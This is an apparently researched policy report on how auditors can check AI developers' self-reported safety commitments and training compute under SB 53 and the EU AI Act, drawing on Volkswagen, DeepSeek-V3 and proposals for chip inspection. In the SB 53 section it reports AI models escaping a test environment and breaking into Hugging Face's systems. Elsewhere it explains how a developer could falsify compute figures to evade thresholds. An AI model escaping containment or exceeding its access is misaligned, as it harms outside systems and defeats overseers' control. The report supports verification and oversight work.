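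The fall from 58 overstates how much companies changed. The researchers made several indicators harder to meet and scored four companies for the first time, which averaged about 21. Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49. But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. The index's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

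The index measures disclosure, and a company can earn credit for a figure that nobody outside the company has confirmed. IBM's score of 95 means that IBM has given outsiders a lot to test, but it does not establish that what IBM disclosed is accurate.

Promises are even harder to assess, because a company can lower its standard and then truthfully report meeting it. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded leading developers on safety and gave none higher than a C+. Its reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The grades depend on the institute's view of what a company should do, but anyone with copies of the old and new commitments can compare them. SB 53 at least requires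 large developers to publish material changes to their frameworks within 30 days and give a reason.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came about a month after it took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it classed as "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's published safety plan, the Preparedness Framework, required extra safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to protect against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

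OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It argued that the safeguards applied only to a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous.

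If the Midas Project has read the framework correctly, OpenAI's own documents come close to proving a breach, because they state the rule and place the model in the category that triggers it. The only remaining question is whether the safeguards were in place. If OpenAI has read it correctly, the case depends on how autonomous the model was. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. An outsider cannot settle that disagreement from the published report.

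OpenAI's point about ambiguity would help it more against a charge of making a misleading statement about its compliance than against a charge of failing to follow its own framework. SB 53's penalty section lists these as separate violations, and the good-faith exception covers only statements. OpenAI could defend a statement by arguing that it had read an unclear rule reasonably and in good faith, but if charged with not following the framework, it would have to persuade a court that its reading was right. It would have been safer if it had amended the framework before the release, which SB 53 allows.

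The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and by early December 2026 it had announced no action over the release. It had sued OpenAI over a separate July incident, in which the company's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, subpoenaed OpenAI and filed suit on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Both areas of law are far older than SB 53.

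California's complaint alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident. No court has ruled on the allegations.

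The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far less than SB 53's maximum. If a court counted each of the 80 or so incidents in the complaint as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be about $400,000, though the court could count them differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct, which matters more for deterrence than the fine.

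The incidents also show how much regulators rely on developers to disclose problems. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, AI companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

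### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

Car makers also reported on themselves, and regulators had a standard test to back up the reports. US diesel cars had to meet a limit on nitrogen oxides in a laboratory, where they ran on rollers through a published driving pattern. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road.

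In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, had commissioned the work. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, yet both passed when the researchers tested them in a California regulator's laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit on the road, which made it hard to argue that diesel cars could not.

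The road tests showed the discrepancy but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted to the software behind the discrepancy in September 2015, 16 months after the university published its results. By then, regulators were refusing to approve its diesels for the next year without an explanation. Volkswagen later said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

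AI auditors can copy the basic idea, which is to measure the product in conditions that the maker neither arranged nor can recognise, but some of it will be harder. Anyone could buy a Jetta and take it apart, while a closed developer usually sells outsiders only black-box access. The emissions researchers could also compare their readings with a legal limit in grams per mile. "Long-range autonomy" has no agreed unit, so a tester could find that GPT-5.3-Codex worked alone for long periods and still not prove that OpenAI had broken its framework.

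Regulators' leverage also differs, because Volkswagen needed approval for each year's cars, while SB 53 gives California no licence to withhold from an AI developer. The Commission's power to restrict a model's sale in the EU is closer to the leverage that forced Volkswagen's admission, although the Commission would normally use it after the model is on the market.

### What a developer commits itself to by reporting

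In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States to charges that included importing cars by means of false statements, and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. Prosecutors could bring the false-statements charge because Volkswagen had told the authorities that its cars complied with emissions standards.

AI developers now create the same kind of evidence. The Midas Project based its allegation on OpenAI's framework and safety report. California's complaint cites more than 80 incidents, a figure OpenAI gave to the Attorney General's office. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) warns corporate clients that regulators and litigants may compare every compulsory disclosure with what the company tells investors, customers and the public. A mismatch can get a company into trouble even before anyone establishes which version is true.

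A self-reported claim can be checked later only if there is a record of what it originally said. Developers can edit their web pages, so an auditor needs a dated copy or a hash. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can later ask what was redacted.

The claim also has to be specific. A statement that the model solved 14% of 200 named tasks, with five attempts at each, could be shown to be false if someone with access repeated the test or an employee produced the original results. This gives developers a reason to be vague. Under SB 53, a developer risks a penalty if it promises specific safeguards and misses them, but very little if it promises only to take "appropriate measures". The law allows this because it sets no standard for what a framework must promise. Tyler Johnston,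 founder of the Midas Project, described the law's demands as little more than choosing a safety plan and being honest about it.

The EU avoids some of this by naming the items developers must report. A developer asked for its training compute has to give a number rather than a general statement about responsible scaling, and it can be fined if the number is wrong.

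## How can an auditor check a reported amount of training compute?

An auditor can recalculate a compute figure from the size of the model and the amount of text it trained on, or from the number of chips, how long they ran and the share of their capacity in use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that regulators ask developers for both results and compare them.

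### The two estimates

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each training token, the model first predicts what comes next. This forward pass takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. The training software then works backwards through the network to find out how each weight should change, which takes about four more. The total is therefore

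C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of training tokens.

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for any one token, so for these models N is the number of weights used per token. The formula also leaves out attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, which takes more computation as texts get longer. This omission usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%.

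The second estimate is

C = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation.

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second, and utilisation is the share of that peak it achieves. Utilisation in language-model training is typically between 20% and 60%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Peak speed depends on precision, the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, peaks at nearly 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers.

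An auditor needs the model's design and the size of its dataset to use the first formula, and developers guard both closely. Chip and time records are usually less sensitive, and a cloud company may hold its own copy. This is partly why Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the chip-based estimate for regulation.

### DeepSeek-V3, worked through

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, contains enough information to try both methods. The model has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

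Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. That is about 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so each chip must have averaged about 343 trillion operations per second. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, gives speeds and utilisation rates that imply a 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion operations per second. The two estimates therefore match if the chips ran at about 35% of peak, which is well within the usual range.

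However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. The same speed is only about 17% utilisation when measured against the 8-bit peak, so an auditor might wrongly suspect an honest figure. Zhao and colleagues report 38.94% utilisation measured against the 16-bit peak, and multiplying that percentage by the 8-bit peak would give twice the correct answer.

| Method | Calculation | Result (FLOP) |
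|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek's own count per token | 250 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Chips, 16-bit peak | 2.664 million hours at 38.94% | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Chips, 16-bit peak, all attention counted | 2.664 million hours at 43.73% | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Chips, 8-bit peak by mistake | 2.664 million hours at 38.94% | 7.4 × 10^24 |

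The two utilisation rates describe the same training. Because a model that predicts the next token looks only at earlier ones, about half of the grid of token pairs in its attention calculation goes unused. Only the higher rate includes the unused half. Every result in the table is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but for a model closer to the threshold, these choices could determine whether the strictest rules apply.

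The exact match between the second and third rows is weaker evidence than it looks. Engineers calculate utilisation from tokens processed per second and the operations each token needs, so this chip-based estimate depends on the model's design. The comparison really tests speed. Zhao and colleagues report that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 54 days, or 2.667 million chip-hours, almost exactly what DeepSeek reported.

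That agreement may partly reflect how DeepSeek calculated its total. Its report gives a rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly 2.664 million chip-hours, which suggests that DeepSeek multiplied the rate instead of adding up a log. DeepSeek also says it never returned to an earlier checkpoint and repeated work, which would have added chip-hours without adding to the token count. An auditor would want the log to confirm both the total and the absence of repeated work, because the published figures are consistent but all come from DeepSeek.

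### How far apart is too far?

Erben and colleagues call this kind of comparison a test of "concordance". Honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two when someone has to guess some of the inputs. The researchers suggest that a gap of more than a factor of ten would be evidence of non-compliance. If the gap is between two and ten, an auditor has reason to ask for the inputs behind each estimate but not yet to accuse anyone.

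A regulator can also make its own estimate from energy use, which the AI Act requires developers to document. Suppose a run used 10 million kilowatt-hours, and each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws one kilowatt. The run must have taken about 10 million chip-hours. If the developer declared 4 million, it has to explain the rest. To understate its chip-hours, a developer must therefore also understate its electricity use, which the power company measures separately.

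A developer that falsifies all the inputs consistently will pass a check that only compares its own figures. Erben and colleagues concede this and say that direct verification would require the regulator or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

A developer might need to falsify only two figures to understate its training compute. For example, a hypothetical developer trains a model with 200 billion active weights on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Its chips have a peak of 10^15 operations per second and run at 40% of that peak for 12.5 million hours. The developer then reports 7.5 trillion tokens and 20% utilisation. The estimate from model size and tokens and the estimate from chip use both come to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. The reported chip-hours are true, so they match the cloud bill. The electricity bill is probably consistent with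 the false utilisation figure too, since a chip's power consumption is not simply proportional to its speed.

An auditor could expose this lie by timing the developer's training code on the same kind of chip. Each chip would process about 333 tokens per second, whereas the report implies 167. The developer might slow the code down for the test, so the auditor would need some assurance that the tested code was the code used in training, such as a hash recorded during training.

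### Cloud billing records

Many developers rent their chips from companies that need accurate records to bill them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators use these records to check developers' reports. The bills already show what hardware each customer rented and for how long, and Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find them very difficult or impossible to alter.

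An auditor can estimate the most computation a customer could have done by multiplying the chip-hours on its bill by the chips' peak speed and a plausible utilisation rate. Suppose a company rented 1,000 H100s for 90 days and had no other chips. At 60% of their 8-bit peak, the H100s could have performed about 9.3 × 10^24 operations, so the company almost certainly did not train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. An honest developer could use such a bill to show that it was below that threshold without revealing anything about the model's design.

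A bill for rented chips is more useful for detecting overstated compute than understated compute. If the chips could have performed at most 4 × 10^25 operations, a declared run of 6 × 10^25 would have been impossible on them. If the developer declares 10^25, the rest of the capacity may have gone to experiments or to answering customers' questions, so the bill doesn't show that the developer understated the run.

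Cloud companies can often measure more than they bill for. AI chips contain counters that record how many instructions they have executed, and network traffic can show which machines were working on the same job. The counters could expose the hypothetical developer above by recording about twice the work it declared. Some of these measurements need privileged access to the rented machines, and customers would have to agree to let the company collect them. The measurements still give only an upper limit on training compute, since some of the recorded operations may belong to other work.

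A developer can also split a run between several cloud companies so that none sees the total. Heim and colleagues therefore want each company to estimate how fast a customer could compute, as well as how much computing the customer has done. A customer with enough chips to finish a very large run in three months would stand out even if it left after one month. The amount of data moving in and out of the rented machines can suggest that machines elsewhere were part of the same run.

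These records are most convincing when the cloud company has no stake in the result. Google trains its own models in its own data centres, so its internal records are another form of self-reporting. The European Commission would also need other governments' help to demand records from data centres outside Europe. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75% of data centres are there. They suggest that developers could instead voluntarily ask their cloud companies for the data and submit it as proof.

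### What should the total include?

The best-known figure in DeepSeek's report is the training cost of about $5.6 million. DeepSeek added up the chip-hours for pre-training (2.664 million), teaching the model to handle longer texts (119,000) and post-training (5,000), then multiplied the total by an assumed rent of $2 per hour. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes researchers' pay, because it covers only chip time.

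In early 2025 many people nevertheless compared the $5.6 million with what American companies spent on developing AI. Critics called the figure misleading because they didn't think the rent for the final training run was a fair measure of what it cost to create the model, though they had little reason to dispute the multiplication. Erben and colleagues give one reason to prefer compute over cost as a legal threshold: nobody has settled whether a training cost should include staff and experiments.

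Erben and colleagues propose counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model's weights. They would exclude abandoned experiments because these add to general knowledge but leave nothing in the final weights. However, chip records cover both abandoned and successful work, so someone has to classify each job. A dishonest developer could relabel part of its real training run as a failed experiment. An auditor can make this harder by asking for the total chip-hours first and then for evidence supporting each deduction.

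Synthetic data, meaning training data generated by another model, is harder to classify. Erben and colleagues would usually exclude the compute used to make it, because the developer can reuse the data to train other models, as with text written by people. But an explanatory passage in the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that should count. This compute would also be hard to measure. Generating a hundred answers and keeping the best takes ten times as much compute as generating ten and keeping the best, but the finished dataset is the same size.

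When a new model is distilled from a teacher model, one proposal would count the compute the teacher uses to produce outputs for the new model, but not the compute used to train the teacher. DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 series of models, and the cost table in the DeepSeek-V3 report has no line for creating those models. Distillation is also hard to separate from synthetic data, because a developer could save the teacher's answers as a reusable dataset and argue that the compute used to produce them no longer counts. If the teacher belongs to another company and runs on that company's chips, the developer may not know how much compute it used.

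The simple formula can undercount compute for reinforcement learning, because the model generates many attempts at a task and may train on only some of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, while training on it takes six. Suppose a model with 50 billion active weights generates 10 trillion tokens and the developer trains on the best quarter of them. Generating the attempts takes 10^24 FLOP and training on the selected ones takes 7.5 × 10^23. An auditor who applied the formula only to the tokens used for training would miss more than half of the compute. Erben and colleagues' rule would include both generation and training, because the attempts come from the model in training and help to update its weights.

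Their rule also needs exceptions that a developer could exploit. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture of experts, the total could be 10^25 FLOP if only one model is counted, or 10^26 if all ten are. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest component. They admit that this might let a developer hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they see no evidence that anyone does so.

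### Estimates from outside the company

Without a developer's records, outsiders have to estimate the inputs. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates how much computing power each leading developer uses. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the amount a developer uses differs from the amount it owns, because some developers rent most of their chips and some technology groups rent theirs out to rivals. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), also from Epoch AI, warns that these estimates are more tentative than the organisation's standard data work. Even a correct company-wide total does not show how much computing power went into one model.

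In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. He added that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that AI companies generally keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

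Anthropic had corrected an outsider before. According to a correction that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Anthropic contacted a writer about Claude 3.7 Sonnet and said that it would not consider this a 10^26 FLOP model and that training it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The two statements are consistent, since $30 million would buy about 2 × 10^25 FLOP at the price per operation implied by DeepSeek's report, well below 10^26. But both came from Anthropic, so this again shows only that one company's own figures agree with each other.

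Outsiders may overestimate compute when they infer it from a model's abilities. More pre-training compute generally improves a model's predictions of text, and better predictions generally go with higher test scores, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could estimate compute from test scores. Kaplan's article gives reasons to distrust this method. It compares models by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and by scores on an index of general capability.

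IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but a lower score (137 against 149). An auditor estimating pre-training compute from the scores would probably have guessed that o3 used more, but the losses suggest that GPT-4.5 did. Kaplan's explanation is that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's abilities without changing its pre-training loss. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same loss with less compute, so an auditor could not reliably estimate compute even from a measured loss.

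Kaplan's statement is a self-report. It is hard to disprove because it covers "most" models, and a single model above 10^26 would not contradict it. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) describes McCandlish's version as referring to a single training run. If Anthropic counts pre-training and later reinforcement learning as separate runs, the total for a finished model could be higher.

Anthropic also has reasons to prefer a low number, which makes it look efficient to investors and puts most of its new models below the compute threshold in California's SB 53. But McCandlish said Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25, which he expects would affect Anthropic more than most other developers. A company trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to ask for that.

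When an outside estimate is higher than a developer's own figure, the auditor has grounds to request records but little basis for alleging a false report. Some of Anthropic's records are held outside the company. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic rents chips from Google, so an auditor could use Google's bills to put an upper limit on the compute used for any training done there, though Google is also one of Anthropic's main competitors.

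## How could chip counts and chip records reveal an undeclared training run?

An auditor can check a developer's declarations against its cloud bills, but a hidden training run has no declaration to check. The auditor then has to show that the run did not happen. One way is to identify every AI chip the developer could use, account for how each was used over time, and show that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden run.

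Even flawless records from every registered chip would not reveal a training run on 10,000 unregistered ones. A developer might also combine small violations, using some unexplained chip time at a known site and a few chips at an unknown one. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a limit for known sites and a limit for unknown sites, each stricter than the limit for the two together.

### Snapshots, inspections and a register

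Shavit's 2023 scheme begins with snapshots. At random moments, each chip's firmware, or built-in software, saves a hashed copy of the weights on that chip. The timing has to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide its weights among many chips, and the weights change with every step of training. Each snapshot therefore captures only part of the model at one point in training.

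The developer has to match each snapshot with a record of the training that produced exactly those weights. It must keep such records even for small experiments, because a fragment of a small model looks much like a fragment of a large one.

Developers have unlimited physical access to their own chips, so with enough effort they could defeat the firmware. Most such attacks damage the chip, so Shavit also proposes physical inspections. Inspectors would choose chips at random by serial number and examine them on site or have them shipped to a neutral location. They would confirm that the developer still has each chip, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.

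A random draw works only if the list of chips is complete. Shavit proposes that governments record every AI chip as it leaves the factory and update the register whenever a chip changes owners. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this is feasible because few companies can make the parts. TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

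Chips already carry serial numbers, but the snapshot firmware and the international register are still proposals. Nvidia has set a precedent for the firmware by selling graphics chips that detect cryptocurrency mining and limit it. Recognising AI training is harder because the same chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish these from training. Some chips would therefore need an exemption, and the scheme could check only the chips that a developer agreed to have monitored.

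### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can leave most chips alone, because one snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose it. Shavit's formula gives s, the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period:

s = [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)] × (M ÷ T),

where q = [H ÷ (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × M)).

Here p is the chance of detection the auditor wants, M is the length of the monitoring period in days and T is the length of the run in days. H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the FLOP one chip can perform in a day, C is the number of chips the developer owns and f is the number of snapshots each chip saves per day. Finally, q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip will expose the run. It equals the share of chips that took part in the run, multiplied by the chance that a chip that took part saved at least one snapshot.

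Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100s hides a year-long training run of about 10^25 FLOP among them. At full 16-bit speed, the run takes about 115,000 chip-days, so 314 chips can finish it in a year. If each chip saves an average of 0.1 snapshots a day, or three every 30 days, the chance that it saves none in a 30-day period is e^−3, or about 5%. The chance q that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot of the run from that period is therefore 0.314% × 95%, or about 0.3%. To have a 90% chance of detecting the run over the year, the auditor has to inspect about 63 chips every 30 days, or roughly 770 in total.

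Shavit's other results show how the number of inspections changes with the size of the run and of the developer's stock of chips.

| Inspections a year for a 90% chance of detection | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run of 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | Too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |

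Assuming full speed is cautious. Even at 40% of the H100's faster 8-bit peak, the run would need about 390 chips rather than 314, so inspectors would be more likely to pick one of them.

The 90% figure applies to runs that reach twice the limit. If the rule forbids runs above 10^25 FLOP, a snapshot from before that point doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there, so Shavit's calculation counts only later snapshots. To have the same chance of catching a run that only just reaches the limit, the auditor would have to investigate any run past half the limit and inspect about 1,540 chips a year.

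Owners can also collude by splitting a run between them. Suppose ten companies each own 100,000 chips and contribute about 31 of them to a shared run. An auditor who makes 771 inspections at one company has about a 21% chance of finding the run. Making 771 inspections at every company brings the chance back to 90%, but takes ten times as many inspections. Shavit proposes treating all the owners as one, which in an international agreement means sampling from all the AI chips in the world.

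In 2023 Shavit estimated how many inspectors that would take. With 10 million chips in the world, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a 10^25 FLOP run would require about 232,000 inspections a year, or about 232 inspectors if each can check 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The world now has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to the Epoch AI data that Koopmanschap and Barten use. On Shavit's other assumptions, the number of inspectors would have to grow to about 470, or about 160 if the average chip is no faster than an H100. Both figures are still roughly comparable to the size of the nuclear inspectorate, although the rate of 1,000 chips per inspector is a guess.

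Governments may object more to giving inspectors access than to staffing the inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) offers the nuclear treaty New START as a precedent for inspecting data centres. The treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 on-site inspections a year. One visit to a data centre could cover many chips, but a worldwide sample would still involve far more visits.

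### Accounting for every chip-hour

Shavit's inspectors look for traces of a forbidden run. In compute accounting, the auditor instead adds up all the declared work at a known site and checks whether it explains the time the chips were active. Baker and colleagues' simplest version uses this formula:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days, which gives 21.6 million chip-hours, and declares training and customer service totalling 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the auditor assumes 50% utilisation, the declared work accounts for 16.7 million chip-hours, and the other 4.9 million would be enough for a hidden run of about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. But if the chips ran at 40% utilisation, the declared work took 20.8 million chip-hours, and only 0.8 million are unaccounted for.

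An auditor who can't tell 40% utilisation from 50% therefore can't distinguish an honest developer from one hiding a large training run. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the programming. They suggest estimating it from similar jobs or from a model of how the chips work, and choosing a high figure so that the declared work accounts for less chip time. That makes it harder to hide a run but raises more false alarms.

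The margin of error also matters more at larger sites. With 100,000 chips, a 10% gap over the same 90 days would mean that nearly 4 × 10^25 FLOP could go undetected. Baker and colleagues think such methods suit situations where a small amount of undeclared work would do little harm.

Cloud companies already count chip-hours for billing, but nobody yet has a reliable way to calculate how many chip-hours a job should have taken when the developer may be trying to mislead the auditor. Other versions of compute accounting add physical evidence, such as the electric current studied in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* or the data traffic that Cankaya and colleagues propose recording. All of these versions also depend on the declared work being real.

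### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence because any one method may fail. Each layer alone could check both declared and undeclared activity if it worked fully.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the work each chip did | Some features are on sale, but a state could probably defeat them |
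| Network taps | Traffic that the declared work does not explain | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Activity that the declared work does not explain | Auditors need better ways to turn readings into amounts of work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Runs or sites that employees know about | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Could start soon |
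| National intelligence | Secret sites, purchases and communications | Already in use, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The layers that depend on people are the most practical for now. Large models are built by large teams. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. But secrets will be easier to keep as AI takes over more of the engineering and fewer people need to know about a run. These layers also protect the technical ones, because tampering with thousands of chips takes staff, any of whom might reveal it.

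### Reports signed by the chip

Hardware attestation could replace some inspections. A chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement about the software it is running, and an auditor can check the signature remotely. In Baker and colleagues' design, a feature called secure boot stops the chip from starting without approved system software. That software then issues a signed certificate for each job, identifying the code and data used to produce a particular model. If the owner can't switch the software off or delete certificates, the auditor can also use the full set to confirm that the chip ran no other jobs.

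Parts of this exist. Nvidia and other companies have built or announced chips with confidential computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic. Developers can also use open-source software to make a limited form of certificate. A complete set of certificates for every job exists only as an outline.

The security features of today's chips have serious weaknesses. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of these features. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They see more promise in separate monitoring devices, which engineers can design for security alone and add to existing chips.

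A chip could also keep a running total of its operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that Nvidia designed the H100's counters to find faults, not to prevent owners from falsifying them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use.

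Attestation might also show where a chip is. Servers in known places would send it messages and time the signed replies, since a distant chip cannot answer as quickly as a near one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought this was two to four years away. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

### Limits on the links between chips

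Even without seeing what chips are doing, an auditor may be able to show that the chips could not have taken part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups.

The idea works because training usually requires far more communication than answering questions. When several groups of chips train one model together, each group works on different data, and then they must combine their corrections to the weights. In Scher and Thiergart's example, Llama 3.1 405B, the 405 billion corrections take up about 810 gigabytes. Each group has to send and receive that much every 6.2 seconds, or about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. A group that only processes users' text needs about 85 kilobytes per second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

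A limit of one megabit per second would therefore allow the text through, but a single exchange of corrections would take about 75 days. Developers can compress the corrections and exchange them less often. But even if they shrank them sixteenfold and shared them only once every 500 steps, each exchange would take about 4.7 days. Computing those 500 steps takes only 52 minutes, so training would be more than 100 times slower.

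Inspectors could confirm such limits by examining cables and installing cameras, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build the system by slightly modifying existing network equipment, but it remains a proposal. It would also hinder legitimate work, because images and video need more capacity than text, and loading a new model of this size would take as long as exchanging the corrections. Scher and Thiergart suggest a switch that opens the fast connection briefly, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would have to monitor those openings, because a developer could also use them to exchange corrections.

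Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for this method. Much of its computation goes into generating attempts at a task, which looks the same from outside as answering customers. In the earlier example of a model that trained on the best quarter of its attempts, generating them took more than half of the compute. Separate groups of chips could generate the attempts while sending out little except text. They would need updated weights from time to time, but could receive them when the switch opened. How much the wait for new weights would slow the developer depends on how well a model can learn from attempts made by a slightly older version of itself.

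Link limits are therefore better evidence against hidden pre-training than against hidden reinforcement learning. Shavit's snapshots would still work if the firmware also ran on chips that generate text, since those chips hold the model's weights too. Compute accounting would still add up the operations, but the auditor would need to find out whether the developer had trained on output it declared as customer service.

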